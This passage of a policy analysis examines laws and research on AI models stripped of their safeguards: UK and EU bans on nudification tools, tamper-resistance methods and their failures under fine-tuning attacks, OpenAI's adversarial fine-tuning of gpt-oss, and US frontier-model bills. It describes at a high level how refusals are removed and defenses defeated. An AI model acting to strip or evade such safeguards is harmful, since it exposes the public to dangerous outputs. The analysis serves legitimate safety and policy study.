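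The output is harder to condemn here because an adult can consent to it. A tool for this purpose might therefore have some lawful users, and its maker could claim to have had only them in mind. Under the Act, someone makes or supplies a thing for this use if "a reasonable person", looking at all the circumstances, would think so, whatever the maker privately intended. A line on the website about artistic use wouldn't help the maker much if the menus and advertisements suggested otherwise. But a developer with a borderline product can't be sure in advance how a court will apply this test.

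Safeguards matter only as a defense, for which the accused must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. A company that runs its tool on its own servers could check consent, block certain requests and close accounts. Someone who publishes the weights can do none of this after they are downloaded, and a prosecutor might argue that not publishing them was a reasonable step.

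A general image model with no safeguards counts as a nudification tool under this law only if the prosecutor shows that a reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use.

### The EU ban and the missing safeguard

The EU went further, largely because of the outcry over Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), users had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, with it. Grok is a general-purpose product, so a ban limited to tools built for making such images would probably not have covered it.

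*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

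A provider may not put a system on the market if producing this material is its intended purpose. The ban also covers a system with no such purpose if it meets three conditions, set out in the text that the Future of Life Institute reprints as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

1. The way the system works makes the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Getting that output doesn't require "significant technical modification".
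3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

So the EU now defines a forbidden product partly by a missing safeguard. The regulation's recitals, or introductory notes, give examples of what could count as a safeguard, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and systems for detecting abuse. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the regulation the same way in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, which advises that the ban extends to providers of general-purpose generators who fail to put reasonable safeguards in place.

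The European Parliament's version banned the systems but exempted developers and users who had implemented "effective safety measures", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*. The final law, as negotiated, makes the lack of safeguards part of the ban. That probably means an authority must show that a company's safeguards were inadequate, whereas a British defendant must prove they took all reasonable steps.

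The EU rule would apply to missing safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. It would therefore treat the image-making equivalents of models 1, 2 and 3 alike, although the first never had safeguards, someone deliberately stripped them from the second, and the third lost them by accident. If each readily produces the forbidden images, nobody has to investigate its history. The company behind model 3 couldn't rely on its good intentions, and someone who deliberately weakened a model's refusals by training it on harmless material couldn't avoid the rule with records that made the change look accidental.

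The drawback is that a provider can't easily tell how much protection is enough. The recitals call safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The regulation sets no pass mark like China's 95%, and it doesn't specify how often an outcome must occur to be "reproducible". If a system produces a forbidden image for one request in 1,000, a person who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and software can make the requests overnight. A large company can at least copy its competitors, but a small developer may not know what the state of the art is, and that standard will change.

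Both parts of the ban share this uncertainty, but the part on adults needed far more exceptions. The part on child sexual abuse material has one, for cases where national law recognizes a defense. According to the recitals, this covers police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban. The part on adults applies only to realistic material that shows identifiable people, without their consent, and only if it shows certain parts of the body or explicit activity. It also excludes edits that don't make existing material more revealing, such as a change of brightness, and the recitals allow for emergency medical use on patients who can't consent. All these limits were needed to define one kind of picture, so a law on text models that answer everything would need a comparable set for each subject it covered, such as malware or weapons.

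### Objections and first steps toward enforcement

Few people defend nudification apps, so most of the published objections concern the way the EU made the law. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but says that lawmakers rushed the ban and put it in the wrong bill. The AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. EDRi also objects that companies in the EU can still export systems that are illegal to sell there. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland warned that new prohibitions could delay a bill that businesses were waiting for. Ireland supported adding the ban. Lawmakers justify the ban in the regulation's recitals by saying that the spread of these apps had created an "urgent need".

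The recitals also address concerns about free expression, describing the ban as narrow because it doesn't cover consenting adults or unrealistic art and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose providers. This is convincing for the images the law forbids, but less so for lawful images that a cautious company might block. The simplest way to prevent fake nudes reliably is to refuse all nudity, including life drawing and medical illustration. Unlike China's standard, which limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse, the EU ban has no limit on refusals, although the recitals state that it doesn't affect other nude material.

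Children's groups tend to want more. The 5Rights Foundation, whose coalition had campaigned for the prohibition, welcomed it in *5Rights' Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, but the title suggests that the foundation still sees gaps to close.

There is little enforcement to judge yet. The EU ban is only days old, and in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times. A Belgian draft law would appoint the necessary authorities, but the country's parliament hasn't scheduled a vote on it. The British nudification offense has been in force for about five months, a short time to investigate and try a case about software.

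### Three harder cases

The table shows how the three laws would probably apply to products less clear-cut than a purpose-built app. Courts have not yet interpreted the laws, so the entries are based on readings of their wording.

| Product | British offense on child sexual abuse images | British nudification offense | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image model with good safeguards | No | No | No |
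| The same model without safeguards | Probably not | Depends on what a reasonable person would think | Yes, if it readily produces the forbidden images |
| Add-on file made for the forbidden images | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Text model that answers everything | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for a law on uncensored models. Model 2, the chat model edited to refuse nothing, is outside all three laws if it produces only text. Both British offenses concern images, and the EU ban on intimate material covers "images, videos, audio or similar material". A prosecutor might argue that the model facilitates the creation of child sexual abuse images by explaining how to make them, but nobody made it for that particular use, and it answers those questions because it refuses nothing.

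Another part of the British Act comes a little closer. It extends the existing offense of possessing a paedophile manual to cover advice about creating these images, though this wasn't in force by late August either. The Scottish version applies to any item that "contains advice or guidance", and an item can be anything in which information is recorded. A file of weights records information in some sense, and a model that refuses nothing could probably be made to write such advice, but so could some official releases. A court would more likely look for advice that a person could read than treat a large share of the world's language models as illegal manuals.

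The British approach fits add-on files better. An add-on is a small set of weight changes that a user loads alongside an image model to teach it a new subject or style. The original model still provides most of the ability to make pictures, and it may be lawful. The British offenses cover the add-on because it is "information in electronic form" and because they include things that only facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse images. A person who makes an add-on for that purpose commits the offense, but the developer of the original model does not.

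The EU ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes a system from the model underneath it. An add-on generates nothing by itself, so its maker could argue that it isn't a system. Anyone who built it into a working app would have a much weaker argument. The EU also prohibits using a system to make the forbidden material, but the AI Act's rules for users don't cover personal, non-professional activity. A person doing this at home would be subject to national criminal law instead.

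Some add-ons have no single purpose. A file that teaches a model an actor's face could be used for parody or for fake nudes, depending on what else the user loads. British courts would have to decide the file's purpose from the circumstances, including how the uploader advertised it. Their decision would again depend partly on labels and stated purposes, though they would judge these by the standard of a reasonable person.

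The hardest case for the EU is an open-weight image model whose developer included sensible safeguards that a user can remove. The developer has to allow for foreseeable ways around the safeguards, but only those that work "without significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. Turning off a separate filter is hard to describe as a significant modification, so a developer who relied on one could be in breach from the day of release. Retraining the model probably is significant, in which case regulators would pursue the person who publishes the retrained version.

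A ready-made add-on or removal tool falls between the two. It can change the weights a good deal, but it takes the user only a few minutes. If significance depends on how much the model changes, the original developer is probably safe, but if it depends on the user's effort, the developer may have to make the safeguards hard to remove before publishing the weights. The recitals make some allowance for open-source releases in correcting misuse afterward, but no explicit allowance in the safeguards a model needs at release.

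## Tamper resistance as a condition of release

The EU's ban on nudification systems leaves open whether a developer must make safeguards hard to remove before publishing a model's weights. A law could require this by allowing a release only if removing the safeguards, or restoring a dangerous ability that the developer left out, took more than a stated amount of effort. Such a law wouldn't need to define a stripped model, because it would regulate the original before anyone strips it, while one known company still has the only copy.

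In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly propose that developers open up a model only as far as they have shown that doing so is safe.

### A budget and a harm level

Stated formally, the condition contains two numbers, a budget B and a harm level h. Let M be the model, c a change that someone could make to it, and H a score for how harmful the changed model is. The model is resistant at budget B and harm level h if

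H(c(M)) ≤ h for every change c that costs at most B.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, came close to this wording. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning, and required the model to remain safe afterward. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.)

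The model has to meet the harm level as released, because leaving it alone counts as a change that costs nothing. Some official models might not meet it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of tampering tests, graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. Mistral's official 7B chat model averaged 0.64 before any tampering.

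The law would also have to require that the model be useful, since a developer could otherwise pass by overwriting the weights with noise, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out. Damage to the model also matters when judging attacks, because a model that agrees to everything but knows little is not much help to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general-knowledge test. When they dropped that limit, the most harmful version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that they found scored 18% on the test, down from 59%.

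A model isn't resistant if even one change within the budget pushes its score above h. Tests can find such a change, but they can never fully establish that none exists, because failed attempts rule out only the changes that were tried.

Suppose 2% of the possible settings for some attack would break a model. A tester who tries 40 settings at random has a 45% chance of missing them all (0.98⁴⁰). If hobbyists then try 200 between them, the chance that at least one works is 98%. Hossain and colleagues improved on random guessing with software that learned from earlier attempts, but they too could search only the kinds of attack they had thought of. In a survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that testing every variation would take too much computing power, and that safeguards which withstand some attacks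 can fail against others. A certificate could therefore show only that certain testers spent up to B and didn't succeed.

### Protecting the refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which at first seemed to meet such a standard. During training, they repeatedly simulated attacks on the model and adjusted its weights to make the attacks less effective. They applied TAR to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to suppress knowledge useful for making weapons. Then they attacked the protected model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually for 500 steps, and gave it a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

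| Exam subject | Unprotected model | TAR model before attacks | TAR model after attacks | Four other methods after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% to 66.0% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% to 47.5% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% to 42.2% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

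TAR kept most of its effect, while the other methods lost most of theirs. But TAR lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

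In later tests, TAR's protection proved fragile. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its experiments, partly because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model its developers published. Its worst harm score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it scored only about 18% on general knowledge, against about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format.

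Defenses that survive their developers' tests often fail when other researchers attack them. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a defense withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. For defenses added after a model's main training, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with published defenses. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 while keeping most of its general knowledge. In smaller trials, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93. They also applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood all the attacks without making the model much less useful.

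Whether a model passes can depend entirely on the attack budget. The Booster defense lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Against a full-strength version of the same attack, every defended model in that trial scored at least 0.82. A law with a very small B would have approved the Booster model even though a serious attacker could have stripped its safeguards.

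### Leaving the knowledge out

Stripping a model exposes the knowledge behind its refusals, so a model that never learned the answer has much less to expose.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. The strict filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small AI classifier to put harmless documents back in the last phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

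The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of text on the subject for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times longer than models with the best defenses added after training. By the formula the European Commission uses, the attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model.

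Filtering also withstood fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't rise, while the defenses added after training quickly stopped working. This would help the company behind model 3, the business chatbot that lost its refusals by accident. A chatbot built on a filtered model might still stop refusing questions about biological weapons, but it could give little information in reply.

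Filtering therefore makes the label "stripped" matter less. A filtered model with its refusals removed would count as stripped under any refusal test or any definition based on its history, yet it would remain a poor source on biological weapons. An official chat model with knowledge of those weapons would not count as stripped, although anyone could remove its refusals for a few dollars. A regulator assessing how dangerous a model is in a filtered subject would learn more from testing its knowledge of that subject than from testing whether it refuses.

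This protection fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each one. Another defense, circuit breaking, made models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model. That is a fair point about a single passage, but Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of how much less useful a large model is on real tasks when it can search the web but doesn't know the subject.

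Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. When other teams filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes less robust than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise facts to be toxic or to comply with a harmful request, so leaving facts out doesn't prevent either. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

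Filtering's effect on honest users is also less certain than the headline result suggests. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general ability, or in high school and college biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of those comparisons because the subjects overlap with what the filter removes. A doctor or vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects.

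Their models were also fairly weak, and the test was multiple choice. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original exam, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A regulator who used such an exam as the harm score would need to do the same, and would still not know whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

### Answers that can't be trusted

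Another approach accepts that refusals can be removed and makes the stripped model unreliable. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to dangerous chemical and biological questions once someone removes their refusals. A wrong answer might contain one false quantity or temperature, with nothing to mark it as false. Someone who acted on such answers could waste months and a lot of money.

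Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met the targets set in advance. After those seven were stripped of their safeguards, a grader judged 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests to be fatally flawed, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for stripped models without the defense. Determined attackers could still recover some correct material. On one model they reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts, and on some others they recovered considerably more.

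A refusal test would give these models the worst possible score, since they comply with everything. Under the tamper-resistance condition, the result depends on how the law defines harm. The defense achieves nothing if H measures how often a model complies, but it might bring a model under the limit if H measures how often its answers would work.

The defense has serious drawbacks. It works only for a model's first release, because an attacker who has the ordinary version can use that instead, so it can't protect the models people are stripping now. It would also mislead a police unit or a toxicologist who had stripped the model for a good reason, and a false step in a chemical procedure can injure someone. Russinovich says that safe use would need stronger checks on the false content than the study provides, and that making the errors fail safely is an unsolved problem.

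### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In 2025 OpenAI carried out something close to the proposed test before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to make it harmful. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

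The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly zero without any loss of general ability. The model would have failed immediately if the harm score had measured refusals.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. It compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, which it had rated below "High". A model at the High level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat or would pose a comparable danger in hacking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. In hacking, neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal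 safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

So the same model fails under one definition of harm and passes under another. The second is more useful to the public because it measures what an attacker would gain. It also means OpenAI knew people would strip the model's safeguards and released it because it had decided the stripped version wouldn't be dangerous enough to matter.

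OpenAI had also filtered its data to some extent, removing hazardous biological material and roughly halving several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction in biology data. Presumably half of a large collection still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed nearly everything that matched their list. If a law merely required developers to filter their data, they could comply by using a filter that made no difference to what the model could do.

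Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and most of their tests covered harmless tasks that only resemble dangerous ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker working in private might make that many attempts, so a harm score has to specify how many the model gets.

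OpenAI also based its decision partly on how gpt-oss compared with other companies' open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well. That is a reasonable argument for any single release, but if every developer makes it, each can release a slightly riskier model than the last. Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

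*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from such a test before release.

### How large the budget should be

Researchers measure an attacker's effort in steps, tokens, computing power or money, and these measures are hard to convert into one another. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the attack would cost about $100.

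But the attack also needed good data on biological threats, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the harder part. They used an existing research collection that, together with its exams, had cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker starting from nothing might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable help from experts. A law that set B at $10,000 would have to say whether the attacker can use data someone else has already collected. If that is allowed, the whole attack costs $100. Otherwise the model may pass, but only until someone publishes a suitable dataset.

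The same problem applies to the finished model. Most people who use stripped models download them, so only one person has to pay to strip each model. A budget based on what an ordinary user can afford would therefore be far too low. B should reflect what the best-funded person who might share the result would spend.

It also makes sense to limit how much tamper resistance a rule requires. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. In practice the limit may be much lower, since an attacker can switch to another model. With GLM-5.3 freely available, making a weaker model extremely hard to convert for hacking would protect almost nobody.

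For refusals, the choice of budget hardly matters at present because stripping them is so cheap. For today's models to pass, the budget would have to be so low that the requirement would stop only people who weren't trying very hard. For dangerous biological knowledge, a budget in the millions, like the one OpenAI assumed, seems more appropriate because a single success could do enormous damage and a well-funded group might attempt it.

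### Who would test, and how long a pass would last

Developers know their models best and often have the best tools for attacking them. OpenAI used its own training system, which a government laboratory would struggle to match. But developers also want to release their products, and defenses have failed under outside testing before, so there is good reason not to rely on their word.

Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds and document test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They note that these institutes have quite different priorities, and that a model published in one country is available in every country. The institutes would also have to keep up with changes in the models. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often recognize that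 they are being tested.

Testing for tamper resistance would be expensive. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of nine kinds of tampering, or 360 attempts per model, and their models were small. A university that wanted to release a model of the same size would have to pay for similar tests or wait for a public laboratory to run them. Each serious test may also create a dangerous model. OpenAI kept its harmful versions of gpt-oss private, but if several agencies and contractors made such versions of every major release, there would be many more places to steal them from.

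A pass also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers' methods improve while the published weights stay the same. If the cost of an attack halved every year, a model that barely passed at $1 million could be broken for $125,000 three years later. A new technique could cut the cost that much overnight. TAR held up against nearly all of its developers' attacks in 2024, but a certificate issued that summer would soon have been unreliable.

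A regulator could withdraw the certificate, but by then the weights would have spread. Users were downloading gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their survey. The original test would therefore need a budget well above what attackers are likely to spend that year.

Releasing a model in stages would reduce the risk somewhat. A developer could first offer it as a service, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only after outsiders had spent some months trying to break the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues suggest copying the access rules of medical databases. Approved researchers might leak the weights, but outsiders would have a chance to find a weakness before everyone had a copy.

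### What legitimate users would lose

Businesses and researchers download open weights largely because they can fine-tune them. A defense that resists all fine-tuning would remove much of that benefit. Resisting only harmful fine-tuning requires distinguishing it from legitimate fine-tuning, and the weights contain no information about why someone is training them. Teaching a filtered model virology for vaccine work may look very much like teaching it virology for a weapon.

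O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and let only trusted customers connect the model to a database that contains it. A developer that publishes its weights can't control who connects the model to such a database. A hospital that needed the missing knowledge would have to train it back into the published model, which the law had deliberately made expensive, or use the service of a company that keeps its weights private.

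Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with weapons. A business that fine-tunes a model to draft contracts would probably never notice a narrow biology filter, but it would notice TAR, which made the whole model worse. A law that specified only B and h would allow either method, and a developer in a hurry might choose TAR. The usefulness requirement would therefore also need a numerical threshold.

### The case for the rule, and whether it amounts to a ban

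The main argument for the rule is that it applies before release, when the government has to deal with only one company, which has money, lawyers and a reason to cooperate. After release, enforcement means pursuing a thousand uploaders and the hosts that store their copies. The company can't avoid the rule by changing a model's name or description, and officials don't have to prove what anyone intended. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, but say developers can still hope to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble. That may discourage many of the hobbyists who now strip safeguards from models in an afternoon.

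A common standard would also make the present system less arbitrary. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after very little testing.

The argument against the rule is that no model may be able to pass. If h limits how willingly a model answers harmful requests, the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that developers couldn't publish the weights of any current chat model. Base models would probably fail too, since those in the same trial also reached high harm scores after tampering. The rule would then in effect ban open weights. This would also hinder researchers trying to build better defenses, because they need published models to work on.

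Özcan and colleagues, who favor a tiered system, consider the objection that some models will eventually be too capable for any tier to be safe, leaving most of the world without access to them. They answer that restricting access in this way may be the safest course. Someone who values open weights as a check on a few powerful companies would reasonably see that answer as proof of the objection.

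A government could also enforce the rule only against developers within its jurisdiction. If one country imposed the condition alone, whether through a license or through the liability for modified copies that some American bills propose, it could stop its own companies from releasing models while its residents downloaded Chinese ones.

Defining h by ability answers much of the first objection. Weak models would pass at almost any realistic budget, just as they would pass a refusal test combined with a test of ability. The rule would restrict a small number of highly capable models, and might well ban them until someone finds a defense that lasts. GLM-5.3 would almost certainly have failed on hacking, since attackers could get past its safeguards without changing its weights.

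That restriction would be much narrower, but it might widen. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if abilities keep growing at a similar pace.

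## American bills that make the original developer answer for modified copies

A legislature can leave "stripped model" undefined and put duties on whoever released the original. California's legislature took this approach in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, including those caused by "covered model derivatives", a term that included copies other people had modified.

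Developers can't control a model after publishing its weights, as supporters of open weights objected, but they have complete control beforehand and can be fairly sure that someone will remove its safeguards. A duty of reasonable care could fairly require a company to find out what a stripped copy could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to hold back the weights if that was dangerous enough. Requiring the company to prevent the stripping would be unfair, because no published method does that reliably.

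### What California and New York kept

California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 take much the same approach.

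All three laws cover "frontier models", which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Any frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois.

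These duties require documentation and candor. A company that publishes weights has to explain how it handles catastrophic risk. Copies stripped of their safeguards are relevant to that, but the company decides how much to say about them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a barebones framework written in general terms. A developer could probably cover the removal of its safeguards in one sentence.

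According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Someone can therefore strip the safeguards from a frontier model and post it for anyone to download without giving the original developer anything to report.

### Does a hobbyist become a frontier developer?

Most stripped models are derived from models trained with far too little computing power to meet the American threshold. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1/140 of the threshold amount. Training one with 70 billion weights on the same text takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/16 of the threshold.

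A model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, but only if it used every weight for every token. Many large open-weight models use only a small part of their weights at a time, and only that part should count under the European Commission's formula. If the trillion-weight model used 40 billion weights for each token, it would need more than 400 trillion tokens. A very capable open-weight model could therefore stay below the threshold, along with every stripped copy of it.

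A hobbyist might, though, strip a model that did take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the bill that bears most directly on this case. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model using more than the same 10²⁶ FLOP. On the ordinary reading, that definition doesn't cover the hobbyist. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes at most 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, over a million times less than the threshold.

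The bill's definition of a frontier model makes this less certain. It counts the computing power used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A regulator could argue that the total for a stripped copy includes the whole original run, even if someone else did it, and that a hobbyist who added only a millionth of the total has trained a frontier model.

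That argument is weak because the sentence, like the EU's one-third rule, seems written for companies that split one long training run in two. The argument is even weaker against someone who used activation editing, because that person changed the weights without training anything. The bill also never defines "entity", so it may not cover a private individual.

Even if the regulator won, the bill's main duties would not apply to the hobbyist. They apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Abliteration, the startup that sells a stripped GLM-5.3, is very unlikely to have spent that much.

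The wide reading would matter more under the state laws, because they cover ordinary frontier developers regardless of revenue. If California or New York applied that reading, the hobbyist would have to publish a transparency report with the stripped copy, listing such things as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. The hobbyist could presumably comply while stating that there are no restrictions.

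A draft statute by Dean W. Ball instead makes anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, the developer of the resulting version. This settles who is responsible for the change, but it doesn't distinguish removing refusals from teaching a model to draft contracts. The table applies the three approaches to the people behind some of the example models, assuming the original model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

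| Person or company | Frontier developer under the state laws? | Under the July FRONTIER Act? | Developer under Ball's draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the original | Yes | Yes, with the main duties only if it is large | Yes |
| Hobbyist who removed its refusals (2) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, of the stripped version |
| Company that lost refusals by accident (3) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, of its own version |
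| Person who posted a compressed copy (5) | No | No | Unclear |
| Seller of a stripped model it didn't modify (6) | No | No | No |

The last row is awkward because the seller is the easiest downstream person to find, yet can avoid being a developer under any of the three by buying or downloading a model that somebody else has stripped.

### What the FRONTIER Act asks before release

The July FRONTIER Act doesn't exempt open weights. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes publishing weights almost exactly. A company that offers its model as a service and later publishes the weights may have to assess the risk again, because the bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification.

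The bill's definition of catastrophic risk makes modified copies relevant. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's own conduct, including deployment, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain acts by the model, such as helping someone build a biological weapon with assistance that isn't publicly available. Since it is foreseeable that someone will strip out a model's refusals, a careful developer would have to consider what the model could do without them. The bill never mentions refusals, but on this reading it gives the developer a reason to test for their removal.

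It also leaves the developer considerable discretion. The company sets its own risk thresholds, assesses the model against them, and decides whether to release it. A licensed outside organization would check the adequacy of this work only for "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The standard is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open release could meet that standard even if its safeguards were easy to strip, provided the assessor put enough weight on cheap access and competition.

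OpenAI argued in support of gpt-oss that comparable models are already free to download, and the bill is inconsistent about whether that argument would work. It excludes information available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's model wouldn't count. Yet the weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a company could argue that anything a downloadable model provides is public. The exclusion is more specific, which favors the stricter reading, under which each developer would have to justify its own release whatever rivals have released.

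One provision could have an effect that the sponsors probably didn't intend. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights, whether or not it causes harm. If the license lets people modify the model freely, a stripped copy isn't an incident. If it forbids removing the safeguards, every stripped copy arguably is one, and the developer's framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to it. A developer could save itself trouble by dropping the prohibition. (The framework's section on protecting weights from modification covers only "nonpublic" weights.)

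If an outside verifier approved a model and a copy stripped of its safeguards later helped someone kill people, victims would have little chance of suing the verifier. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill says verifiers would get broad immunity, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. This protects honest verifiers from ruinous lawsuits, but it also removes one of the few reasons for a cautious verifier to worry about what happens after release.

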